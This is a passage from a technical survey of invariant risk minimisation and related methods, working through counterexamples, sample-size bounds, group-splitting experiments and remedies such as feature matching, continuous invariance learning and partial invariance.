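A small example shows how a spurious solution can satisfy the invariance condition. Two background cues, grass and fences, help to tell cows from camels. Grass is the better cue in the first country, with means $\mu_1 = (1.5,\ 0.5)$, and fences are better in the second, with $\mu_2 = (0.5,\ 1.5)$. All variances are 1. Neither cue is invariant, but their sum is, because it has mean $1.41$ in both countries when scaled to unit variance. The same classifier is therefore optimal for the sum in both. The example also has one invariant feature, the animal's shape, with mean 1.

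| Features used | Accuracy in both training countries | Accuracy where both cues reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the two cues | 92% | 8% |
| Shape and sum | 96% | 28% |

All three rows satisfy the constraint, and IRM chooses the last because it has the lowest training loss. ERM learns the same predictor because the two countries are mirror images, so the pooled data give both cues equal weight. If we add a third country where both cues are weak, say $\mu_3 = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, the mean of their sum there is only half its mean in the first two countries. No other combination of the cues has equal strength in all three countries, so a predictor that satisfies the constraint can use only the shape.

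In general, the spurious solution needs a direction $p$ in which the ratio of mean to variance is the same everywhere:

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every } e$$

These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and they have a solution whenever the means are linearly independent. $\tilde\mu$ measures how informative the resulting feature is. If $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$ and the classes are not too unbalanced, even a predictor that uses no invariant features beats the invariant one (see the middle row of the table). In Rosenfeld and colleagues' numerical examples, this remained possible until the number of environments approached $d_e - d_c$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant features.

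The lower bound depends on the means being linearly independent. If grass and fences always grew stronger or weaker together, so that every $\mu_e$ was a multiple of the same vector, they could not compensate for each other. With equal variances, two environments would then be enough for any number of cues. So the number of independent ways the spurious features vary matters more than the number of features. This probably explains why three environments were enough in the 2019 simulation, where the environments differed in only one parameter.

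### Nonlinear models

The nonlinear result is more damaging to IRM. Here $f$ can be any function that loses no information, and the representation can also be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that works well on almost all the training data and badly elsewhere. They draw balls around each training environment's spurious mean and its mirror image for the other class, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and is the ERM solution everywhere else.

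With unit variances, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. For 100 spurious features and $\epsilon=2$ this is about four examples in a million. The invariance penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so it is practically zero, and the lower loss outside the balls can make up for it. No realistic amount of data would distinguish this predictor from the truly invariant one.

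If a new environment's spurious mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. The predictor is then wrong on more than about 97% of examples if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough and the training environments were similar enough for one ERM classifier to suit them all. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM generalises only to environments similar to the training ones, where they expect ERM or Group DRO to do just as well.

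This proof shows that a bad predictor can score well on the IRMv1 objective. It does not show that gradient descent would find that predictor, and a network would have to learn a rather strange function to implement it. Kamath and colleagues object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. The construction does not apply when new environments contain the same inputs as the old ones in different proportions. In that case, IRM can in principle improve on ERM, but its practical version can still fail for another reason.

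### A failure that more environments cannot cure

Kamath and colleagues found this failure in the last section's problem with two binary cues. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape, $X_1$, differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The colour, $X_2$, differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments.

Take $\alpha=0.1$ and two training environments with $\beta_e=0.2$ and $\beta_e=0.25$. The shape is the better cue in both. Only two predictors are invariant in the original sense, namely $0.8X_1$ and zero. To find out which predictors pass the scalar test behind IRMv1, write $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$. With squared error, the derivative is zero when

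$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for the other leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. Either $w_2=0$, which gives the two invariant predictors, or $w_1 = 1/(2a)$. Substituting the second option back gives

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These extra solutions exist if $a^2 > 1/2$, that is, if $\alpha$ is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. For $\alpha=0.1$, the solution with the positive sign is $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$, which relies on colour more than ERM does. It has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so IRMv1 with a large penalty weight selects it.

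| Predictor | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692, 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Original IRM | 0.8, 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.625, 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The losses are half the mean squared error. (Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but their predictor's loss is actually 0.30.) As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the weight on colour rises from 0.246 to 0.331, so a stronger penalty makes the model less invariant.

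More environments do not help the test rule out the wrong predictor. For any fixed predictor, the derivative is a straight-line function of $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, it is zero at all of them. The wrong predictor therefore passes the test in every environment of this family. Further environments affect the choice only through the training loss, which is lower for the wrong predictor wherever $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29. IRMv1 would choose the right predictor only if the average $\beta_e$ in training were between about 0.29 and 0.71.

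The failure comes from restricting the classifier to linear functions, whereas the original constraint allows any function of the features. The wrong predictor outputs four different values, one for each combination of inputs, so an unrestricted classifier could adjust each of them separately. When the shape points to $+1$ and the colour to $-1$, the predictor outputs 0.29, but the average label for such examples is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. When both cues point to $+1$, it outputs 0.96, and the averages are 0.95 and 0.93. Its outputs are therefore too close to zero when the cues disagree and too far from zero when they agree. A linear classifier can only scale all the outputs together, and the two errors cancel exactly in the derivative. Replacing the constraint with a penalty does not cause the failure, because it persists when the scalar constraint holds exactly.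 The reduction from many dimensions to one does not cause it either, because linear classifiers of any dimension admit the same predictors.

The practical damage in this example is limited. All the predictors except zero give the answer that the shape indicates, so they are right 90% of the time and differ only in confidence. The extra solutions also do not exist at $\alpha=0.25$, the value Arjovsky and colleagues used in Colored MNIST, the task with red and green digits on which they first demonstrated IRM. With logistic loss, similar failures occur for $\alpha$ below 0.077.

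Kamath and colleagues prove that, for IRM with an unrestricted classifier, almost any two environments from a family can be enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. The proof assumes that the inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that every probability is an analytic function of a parameter $\theta$ that indexes the environments. An analytic function is one that a power series describes, so its values on a small interval determine it everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough. In one continuous family, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, even the infinitely many environments with $\theta$ below ¼ do not identify the right set of predictors. For the scalar test, their proof needs training environments that fill a whole region of parameter values.

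Knowing which predictors are invariant is not enough to tell which has the lowest worst-case loss. In another of their examples, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ in every environment, but no predictor that uses both inputs is invariant. The predictor $0.3X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47, while $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses $0.3X_2$ because its training loss is lower, even though its worst-case loss is close to 0.50.

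One repair for the two-bit failure is to add a second penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, combine IRMv1 with V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. In the table, the invariant predictor has the same loss in every environment, while the wrong one has losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in training. They prove that the combination recovers the invariant predictors for every value of $\alpha$. The proof depends on $\alpha$ being the same in all environments, so that the label is equally noisy given the shape. Without that condition, there may be no predictor that meets both requirements. In the three-variable example, where the noise in the label varies, only $X_1$ and zero pass the IRM test, and neither has equal losses across environments.

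### When invariance is worth its cost in data

These counterexamples leave it unclear when IRM is preferable to ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many training examples each method needs and finds that the better choice depends on the kind of distribution shift.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the average label for a given input does not. Both methods then converge to the same correct predictor. With a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, a loss bounded by $L$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk once the number of examples exceeds

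$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

For IRM, if the set of models is large, the bound is the same except that a 4 replaces the 2. With a million candidate models and $\delta=0.05$, the bound then requires 4% more data, so IRM offers no benefit here.

The methods part ways if some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then converges to a predictor that uses the spurious inputs, and more data will not correct it. For IRM with linear models, the sufficient number of examples is

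$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ bounds the derivative of the loss. The learned weights are then within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal ones. According to this bound, halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data.

This guarantee still requires many environments, because it assumes a strengthened version of the general-position condition with $r=1$. It also assumes that the candidate set excludes predictors close to zero, which would otherwise pass the invariance test trivially. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the invariant variables, the number of environments must grow like $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a quadratic relation and 20 inputs, that is on the order of 400 environments. The bounds are on the total number of examples, so they don't establish how few examples each environment can have.

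### When the invariant features determine the label

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identify a common situation in which even infinitely many environments are not enough. It arises when the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Most data sets labelled by people are probably like this, since an annotator can recognise a cow without using the grass around it. In Colored MNIST the features are only partially informative, because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random and then chose the colours to match the flipped labels. IRM does much better than ERM on that data set, but no better on a variant without flipped labels, in which the colour correlation comes from selecting which images to include.

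Their simplest example has an invariant input $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$, which is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and a spurious input $X_{\mathrm{spu}}$, which agrees with it most of the time. Consider the rule that answers 1 when

$$X_{\mathrm{inv}} + 0.9\,X_{\mathrm{spu}} \ge 0.95.$$

This rule is right for all four combinations of inputs, so it makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can improve on zero errors, so the rule satisfies the IRM constraint in every environment (with error rate as the loss). The same holds for any rule whose weight on $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$ exceeds the size of its weight on $X_{\mathrm{spu}}$. Adding environments with other rates of agreement eliminates none of these rules. But if a new environment contains examples with $X_{\mathrm{spu}}=2$, the rule above answers 1 on all of them, whatever the value of $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$.

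In linear regression, the 2019 theorem holds for any range of inputs. For linear classification, however, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if the invariant features can take values outside the range seen in training. When those features are fully informative, the spurious features must also stay within their training range. Otherwise, several rules would fit the training data perfectly, and the algorithm could not determine from the data which one generated the labels.

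Even with these restrictions, invariance alone is not enough. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry as little information as possible. In the example, $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$ alone carries one bit. The sum $X_{\mathrm{inv}} + 0.9X_{\mathrm{spu}}$ takes four values and carries about 1.5 bits if the inputs agree 90% of the time, so the bottleneck favours the correct rule. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining invariance with the bottleneck works for fully and partially informative features if the ranges in training and deployment overlap enough, so the guarantee would not cover an unfamiliar kind of background.

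### Methods that need far fewer environments

Needing a number of environments proportional to the number of spurious features is impractical if there are thousands of those features. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) show in *Iterative Feature Matching* that IRM and ERM have this limitation and that another algorithm can avoid it. They keep the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with a linear $f$, but let the spurious features be correlated with each other. The covariance matrix of these features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, so no two environments match by coincidence.

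Chen and colleagues' algorithm looks for features whose covariance, given the label, is the same in different environments. It divides the environments into small batches and uses the first to find the largest set of features whose covariances match across that batch. Each later round repeats the search on a new batch, using only the features that survived the previous round. A combination of spurious features may match across one batch by chance but is unlikely to match across a new one. Invariant features always match, so they survive every round. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so removing 1,000 of them takes around ten rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the number of environments needed as logarithmic in the number of spurious dimensions, although this omits further logarithmic factors in the size of each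 batch.

Chen and colleagues prove that, even with random covariances, some purely spurious predictor satisfies the IRM constraint if the number of environments is at most the number of spurious dimensions and the spurious means are linearly independent. In each environment, the zero-penalty predictors again form an ellipsoid through the origin. These ellipsoids generically meet in an even number of points, so they must also meet somewhere other than the origin. For ERM, Chen and colleagues show that any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy in every training environment does no better than guessing once the spurious means reverse.

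Feature matching gets more information from each environment because it compares whole covariance matrices. Each environment supplies about $r^2$ equations for a representation with $r$ features. By a rough count, matching all environments at once would take more than $d/r$ environments, and matching iteratively, in rounds, reduces the number further. In a simulation with 3 invariant features, 32 spurious ones and 1,000 examples per environment, the iterative method had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments, from 3 to 15. IRM and ERM needed many more environments than the matching methods.

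Feature matching relies on a stronger assumption than IRM: the features must have the same distribution in every environment once the label is known. IRM requires only that the average label for given features be stable. The three-variable example violates the feature-matching assumption because the variance of $X_1$ for a given $Y$ doubles from one environment to the other, so the algorithm would discard the true cause. The algorithm also needs the number of invariant features in advance. For images of digits with added noise, Chen and colleagues expected its first stage, which doesn't use labels, to miss the useful features, so they tested related methods that match features while training the classifier. They also describe a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumptions, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it depends on the exact form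 of the data model.

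## Statistical analysis of many small groups

The proofs in the last section mostly assume unlimited data from each environment, so adding environments doesn't reduce the data in each. A real data set has a fixed number of examples $n$, and splitting it into $T$ equal groups leaves $n/T$ in each. ERM uses only the average loss over all the examples, which is the same however we divide them. An invariance penalty requires a separate estimate for each group, and these estimates become less accurate as $T$ rises.

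### Noise and signal in the penalty

Lin and colleagues analyse this problem for V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between groups. In their minimal setting, a model uses either one invariant feature or one spurious feature. With unlimited data, the invariant feature would give the same loss in every group, while the loss from the spurious feature would vary between groups with variance $\tau^2$.

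Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the loss from one example to the next within a group. The average loss over $n/T$ examples then misses the group's true loss by a random error with variance $\sigma^2T/n$. V-REx squares the deviations, so these errors cannot cancel out. If we add up the squared deviations over all $T$ groups, the expected penalty is roughly

$$\underbrace{T\,\tau^2}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{T^2\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{noise}},$$

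where $\tau^2=0$ for the invariant feature. The signal grows in proportion to $T$, but the noise grows with its square. Mini-batches inflate the IRMv1 penalty for the same reason.

Suppose there are 50,000 examples, and the true loss of the spurious feature has a variance of 0.01 across groups. Let the loss variance per example be 1.0 for the invariant feature and 0.5 for the spurious one. Dividing the penalty by $T$, which does not affect the ranking, gives these values:

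| Groups | Examples per group | Penalty, invariant feature | Penalty, spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.00004 | 0.01002 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.110 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.510 |

With 100 groups, the spurious feature has more than five times the penalty of the invariant one. At 1,000 groups the two are equal, and beyond that V-REx favours the shortcut. In general, the ranking flips when the number of examples per group falls below

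$$\frac{\sigma_v^2-\sigma_s^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the loss variances for the invariant and the spurious feature. Here that is $0.5/0.01=50$. The total amount of data does not appear in this formula, so five million examples in groups of 40 would give the wrong ranking too.

Noise leads V-REx to the wrong feature here only because the invariant feature is noisier. If both features had a variance of 1.0, sampling error would add the same amount to both penalties, and the spurious feature would have the higher expected penalty however small the groups were. Chance could still reverse the order in a particular data set, but with 1,000 groups the expected difference of 0.01 would be about six times its standard error, assuming independent errors for the two features. The invariant feature is probably noisier in many cases, because models tend to learn shortcuts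 that predict the label better than the invariant feature does, and better predictions often have less variable losses.

We can also remove this bias by using the spread of losses within each group to estimate the sampling error, then subtracting it from the penalty. With 1,000 groups of 50, the corrected penalties would average 0 and 0.01, each with a standard error of about 0.001. Even with 25,000 groups of two, they would rank the features correctly about nine times in ten. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* takes a related approach to the IRMv1 penalty. It rewrites the sum of squared derivatives so that standard results about averages apply, which is why its bounds are in terms of the total number of examples. The $T^2\sigma^2/n$ term thus comes from squaring a raw estimate and is not a limit on what we could learn from the data. The correction fails only when each group has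 a single example. V-REx then penalises the variance of individual losses, which contains no information about groups.

The signal can also be weak. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) points out that IRM averages the gradient over each environment, so it needs more samples to detect violations of invariance that affect only a small part of the data. If a feature violates invariance on 5% of the examples, the average derivative is a twentieth of what it would be if all of them were affected, and its square is one four-hundredth. The paper reports that IRM needed many samples even in a toy problem where the distribution of the invariant features changed between environments.

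### The proof and its threshold

Lin and colleagues state their formal result as Proposition 1. It assumes that the spurious feature's true loss follows a Gaussian distribution across groups, and that individual losses scatter around their group's true loss with Gaussian noise. It also treats the noise levels $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_s$ as random, drawing each independently from an exponential distribution with density $\lambda e^{-\lambda\sigma}$ (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty weight). The proposition has two parts:

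- If the number of examples per group tends to infinity, V-REx gives the invariant feature the lower expected objective with probability approaching 1.
- If $T$ exceeds a certain constant times $\sqrt n$, V-REx gives the spurious feature the lower expected objective with probability at least 1/4.

The probabilities are over the draw of the two noise levels, because the proposition compares expected values over all possible data sets. The two levels come from the same distribution, so the invariant feature is the noisier one half the time. In half of those cases, the gap between the levels exceeds $(\ln 2)/\lambda$, which reverses the ranking once there are enough groups, so the probability of a reversal is 1/4.

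The $\sqrt n$ threshold appears to be an error. If $T$ equals a large constant times $\sqrt n$, the number of examples per group also grows like $\sqrt n$ and tends to infinity. The first part of the proposition then promises success with near certainty, while the second gives a failure rate of at least one in four. The discrepancy comes from the full proof in the appendix, which writes the noise term as $\sigma T^2/\sqrt n$. The proof sketch in the main text has $\sigma^2T^2/n$, which is correct for the square of a Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2T/n$. With that term, the ranking flips at

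$$T = \frac{n\,\tau^2}{\sigma_v^2-\sigma_s^2},$$

which is of order $n$. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that V-REx can fail with constant probability when the groups stay small as the data set grows. With 50,000 examples the difference matters, since $\sqrt n$ is only 224. In the worked example, 224 groups give penalties of 0.004 for the invariant feature and 0.012 for the spurious one, so V-REx still ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

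The proof covers only V-REx with two fixed features. Lin and colleagues argue that IRMv1 and other variants of IRM have the same weakness, but their evidence is experimental.

A minimum group size also appears in some theory of ordinary training. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for ERM of the form

$$N \ge \frac{a}{E} + b,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per domain, $E$ is the number of domains, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the permitted error and the complexity of the model. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a permitted error of 0.1, each domain needs about 142 examples if there are ten domains and 51 if there are a thousand. It never needs fewer than 50. The requirement comes from inverting an upper bound on the error, so it shows how much data this guarantee needs, not that ERM would fail with less. The floor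 $b$ arises because the proof compares the pooled model with the best classifier for each domain separately, and finding each of those takes a certain amount of data. Zheng did not test the formula experimentally.

### The splitting test

In the test from the first section, Lin and colleagues split the same 50,000 Colored MNIST images, from two original environments, into 4, 8, 16 and eventually 1,024 groups. At the finest split, they randomly assigned images from one environment to groups 1 to 512 and images from the other to groups 513 to 1,024. The reliability of the colour cue therefore changed only once, from 90% to 80%, between groups 512 and 513.

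Test accuracy fell as the number of groups rose. With 1,024 groups, IRMv1 scored 50.4% and V-REx 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Seven other invariance methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3%. These included two of the repairs from the last section, IRMv1 combined with V-REx (52.4%) and invariance combined with an information bottleneck (55.3%).

These scores do not quite match the failure that Proposition 1 describes. The standard test set reverses the colours, so a model that had switched from shape to colour would score about 10%. A score near 50% suggests that the model's output hardly depends on the image. A constant prediction has the same loss on every image, so it has no sampling noise and no penalty, however many groups there are. Any useful predictor incurs a noise penalty. For an ideal predictor based on shape, with logarithmic loss, the variance per example is about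 0.23, which adds 0.0046 to the average squared deviation in groups of 49 images. With a penalty weight of 10,000, this adds 46 to the objective, while using the shape lowers the average loss by only 0.13. Strong penalties would therefore push the outputs towards a constant, much as sampling error made the hard IRM constraint select the zero predictor in Kamath and colleagues' example.

In a second experiment with coloured digits, the reliability of the colour cue changed gradually over 1,000 groups. IRMv1 scored about 50% on both the training and test data, even when Lin and colleagues merged the data into only two groups, so small groups cannot explain its failure there. V-REx seems instead to have relied more on colour as the number of groups grew. It kept a training accuracy of about 80%, but in the version with a linear change, its test accuracy fell from 49% with eight groups to 42%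 with 1,000.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of groups in four other data sets. One is synthetic, with 2,000 examples and spurious features whose reliability changes steadily over time. The others cover insurance claims grouped by the customer's age, houses grouped by year of construction, and records from Alipay's servers grouped by time of day. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the server data, "few" means one group per hour and "many" means one per minute.

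| Data set | Groups (few, many) | ERM | IRMv1 (few, many) | V-REx (few, many) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4, 100 | 25.3 | 55.4, 25.9 | 55.8, 41.9 |
| Insurance fraud | 2, 50 | 72.8 | 71.5, 52.1 | 74.4, 72.9 |
| House prices | 2, 50 | 73.9 | 72.7, 75.4 | 71.0, 68.8 |
| Server load | 19, 1,140 | 57.4 | 66.5, 66.2 | 65.9, 64.0 |

On the synthetic data, IRMv1 lost all its advantage over ERM once the groups had 20 examples each, and on the insurance data it fell far below ERM. But on the house-price data it did slightly better with more groups, and on the server data it beat ERM by nine points even with more than a thousand groups of 30 examples. V-REx lost only one to two points on the three real data sets. The formula would lead us to expect this variation, since the critical group size depends on how noisy each feature is and how much the shortcut varies, as well as on the number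 of groups.

### Small batches from large groups

The problem remains even with large groups if the algorithm estimates the penalty from small batches. In the worked example with two groups, each group has 25,000 examples, and the penalty computed on the full data is correctly lower for the invariant feature. But with batches of 64, 32 from each group, the expected penalty is 0.031 for the invariant feature and 0.026 for the spurious one, so a plain squared penalty favours the spurious feature on average. Larger batches or an unbiased estimate would change this, but collecting more data would not.

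When there are many groups, training also requires choosing how many to include in each batch. Including more groups leaves fewer examples of each, which makes the estimates noisier. Including fewer improves the estimates, but V-REx then misses most of the comparisons between groups. If each batch contains eight groups drawn at random from 1,024, any given pair appears together about once in 18,700 batches. V-REx has nothing to compare in a batch from a single group, but IRMv1 can still compute its derivative because it tests each group separately.

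One response is to choose the groups more carefully. *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (2022) proposes DOMI, an algorithm that samples at two levels to find the most informative subset of a large data set, and reports substantially higher accuracy on new domains. This is indirect evidence that it matters which groups are chosen. The evidence for the bias itself is mainly the arithmetic, because the splitting test changed the group sizes and did not isolate batch composition.

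### Groups that are only roughly alike

Natural groups such as hospitals or authors tend to differ slightly in almost every respect, including the relation between the label and its causes. Requiring exact invariance then rules out useful features, even when there is enough data to eliminate sampling noise.

For example, let the label be $Y = X_1 + wX_2 + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent causes with variance 1. The coefficient $w$ is 0.9 in half the groups and 1.1 in the other half. For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the IRMv1 derivative is zero when

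$$a^2+b^2 = a + bw.$$

This can hold for both values of $w$ only if $b=0$, so the constraint discards $X_2$. Giving $X_2$ the coefficient 1 everywhere would add only 0.01 to the mean squared error in each group, whereas dropping it adds 1.01. The exact constraint would still discard $X_2$ if the coefficients were 0.99 and 1.01, because it applies however small the difference is. Adding more groups can only shrink the set of permitted features.

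With a finite penalty weight $\lambda$, IRMv1 can tolerate some variation between groups. Using both features with coefficient 1 gives a squared derivative of 0.04 in each group. At $\lambda=10$ the penalty is 0.4, which is less than the increase in loss from dropping $X_2$. At $\lambda=10{,}000$ the penalty is 400, so IRMv1 would suppress $X_2$ almost entirely. A weight large enough to eliminate a shortcut can therefore also eliminate a useful cause whose effect varies a little.

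In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023) propose requiring invariance only within a subset of similar environments. In their example, a cause $X_2$ raises the outcome in some environments and lowers it by the same amount in others. Applying IRM across all environments discards $X_2$, which doubles the error variance. If we know the sign of the effect in each environment, we can apply IRM separately to the two groups of environments, and each model can use $X_2$ while still ignoring features caused by the outcome.

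The method has two versions. Partitioning trains only on the environments most like the target environment, where the model will be used. Conditioning trains on all the data but applies the invariance penalty only to those similar environments, so it wastes fewer examples. Both need information about which environments are similar, such as dates. Without it, the number of subsets to search grows exponentially with the number of environments. The theory also requires enough environments within the subset, so if few resemble the target, one must sample many to find them.

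Choraria and colleagues tested the method on house prices by training on houses built between 1910 and 1970 and testing on later ones:

| Method | Houses used for the penalty or training | Average error | Error in worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| IRM, partitioned | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
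| IRM, conditioned | 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Partitioning improved IRM a lot, but dropping the oldest houses also helped ERM, which then had almost the same average error as partitioned IRM. The invariance penalty itself seems to have helped mainly in the worst decade. In classifying terms in computer science papers, the best partial method scored 81.2%, compared with 80.0% for ERM and 79.5% for IRM, a small gain given the variation between runs. On pictures of cats and dogs in different settings, average accuracy was 73.5% for the best partial method, 67.0% for IRM and 62.4% for ERM. But each result was an average of only three runs, and in one setting the standard deviation for IRM was 31 percentage points.

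These experiments show that partial invariance can be better than full invariance, but none used more than six training environments, so they do not test it on many small groups, where the over-constraint should be most severe. Choraria and colleagues also note that ERM would probably beat both versions of IRM in the simplified model behind their first theorem, because that model contains only causes of the label and no shortcuts.

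*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) looks for features that the label influences and whose expected value, given the label and certain other features, is the same in every environment. Checking this for every combination of values would be difficult with limited data, so for features with additive noise, the paper proposes a relaxed penalty that compares only the mean of the noise between environments. This leaves less to estimate in each environment, but it can miss other kinds of change.

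### Predicting the group from the features

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, continuous invariance learning, avoids estimating anything within a single group. If the features $\Phi(X)$ are invariant, the label $Y$ is independent of the group index $t$ once we know the features. IRM checks this by testing whether the features predict the label equally well in every group. Because independence is symmetric, we can also test whether the label helps to predict the group, given the features.

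The method trains two auxiliary models to predict the group index. One, $h$, uses only the features, and the other, $g$, also uses the label. The penalty is the difference between their mean squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(\Phi(X))-t)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(g(\Phi(X),Y)-t)^2\big]$$

If the features are invariant, knowing the label does not improve the prediction of the index, and the difference is zero for the best $h$ and $g$. If they are spurious, the label contains extra information about where the example came from. Training adjusts the main model to reduce the difference, and adjusts $g$ to predict the index as accurately as possible.

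In Colored MNIST, let $t$ be 0 for an image from the first half of the groups and 1 for one from the second. Colour alone gives no information about the half, so the best guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. But the probability that an image comes from the first half is $0.9/1.7=0.53$ if its colour matches the label and $0.1/0.3=0.33$ if it does not. Using the label as well as colour lowers the error to 0.2451, so the penalty for colour is 0.0049. The penalty for shape is zero, because shape matches the label equally often in both halves. The method only needs a few averages over all 50,000 images to estimate these penalties, so the sampling error is about 0.0003 for colour and 0.00001 for shape, even if each group has a single image.

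In the splitting test with 1,024 groups, continuous invariance learning scored 67.2%, compared with 50.4% for IRMv1 and 51.7% for V-REx. It also had the highest accuracy on all four data sets in the earlier table, with 61.0% on the synthetic data, 75.0% on insurance fraud, 79.3% on house prices and 71.3% on server load. On the harder version of the digits task with gradual changes, it reached only 57% to 60%.

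These tests suit the method because it treats the group index as a number. Neighbouring ages, years or minutes are usually similar, and in the splitting test all the groups with the stronger colour cue came first. The other invariance methods treated the indices as unrelated labels, so they could not use this ordering. Hospitals and website users have no natural order, so the auxiliary models would have to predict which of many unrelated groups an example belongs to. That is much harder with few examples per group.

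Because it uses squared error, the method also misses changes that leave the average index the same. Suppose the colour cue is strong in the first and last quarters of a period and weak in between. Images with matching colours then have the same average date as all the others, so the penalty is zero even though the cue is unstable. Lin and colleagues prove a bound in which sampling error shrinks with the total number of examples, but the proof assumes a convex–concave objective, which neural networks do not generally have.

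### Merging similar groups

A simpler way to reduce noise is to merge small groups, but it helps only if the merged groups are alike. In the worked example with 1,000 groups of 50, both features have a penalty of 0.020. If we merge the groups at random into 100 sets of ten, sampling noise falls to a tenth, but the true differences between groups also average out, so their variance falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Both penalties become 0.002, so the V-REx penalty still does not distinguish the features. If we instead merge groups in which the shortcut is equally strong, the full variance of 0.01 remains, and the penalties are 0.002 for the invariant feature and 0.011 for the spurious one.

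In Lin and colleagues' experiments, merging 100 periods of the synthetic data into four raised IRMv1's score from 25.9% to 55.4%, and merging the insurance data from 50 groups into two raised it from 52.1% to 71.5%. Merging minutes into hours barely changed its score on the server data. At least two groups must remain after merging, because IRMv1 works by comparing groups.

Time and age make merging easy because they suggest which groups belong together. In other data, choosing the right groups would require knowing how the shortcut varies, which is often what one is trying to find out. Even on the synthetic data, the right number of groups was not obvious, since IRMv1 scored 55.4% with four groups and 39.4% with five. Lin and colleagues consider merging very hard in practice for this reason.

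### Treating groups as draws from a distribution

Quantile risk minimisation drops the requirement that a model behave identically in every group. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training groups and future groups come from the same distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ over environments. Each model then has a distribution of risks across groups, and the aim is to make a chosen quantile of that distribution as low as possible:

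$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_{e\sim \mathbb{Q}}\{R^e(f)\le t\} \ge \alpha$$

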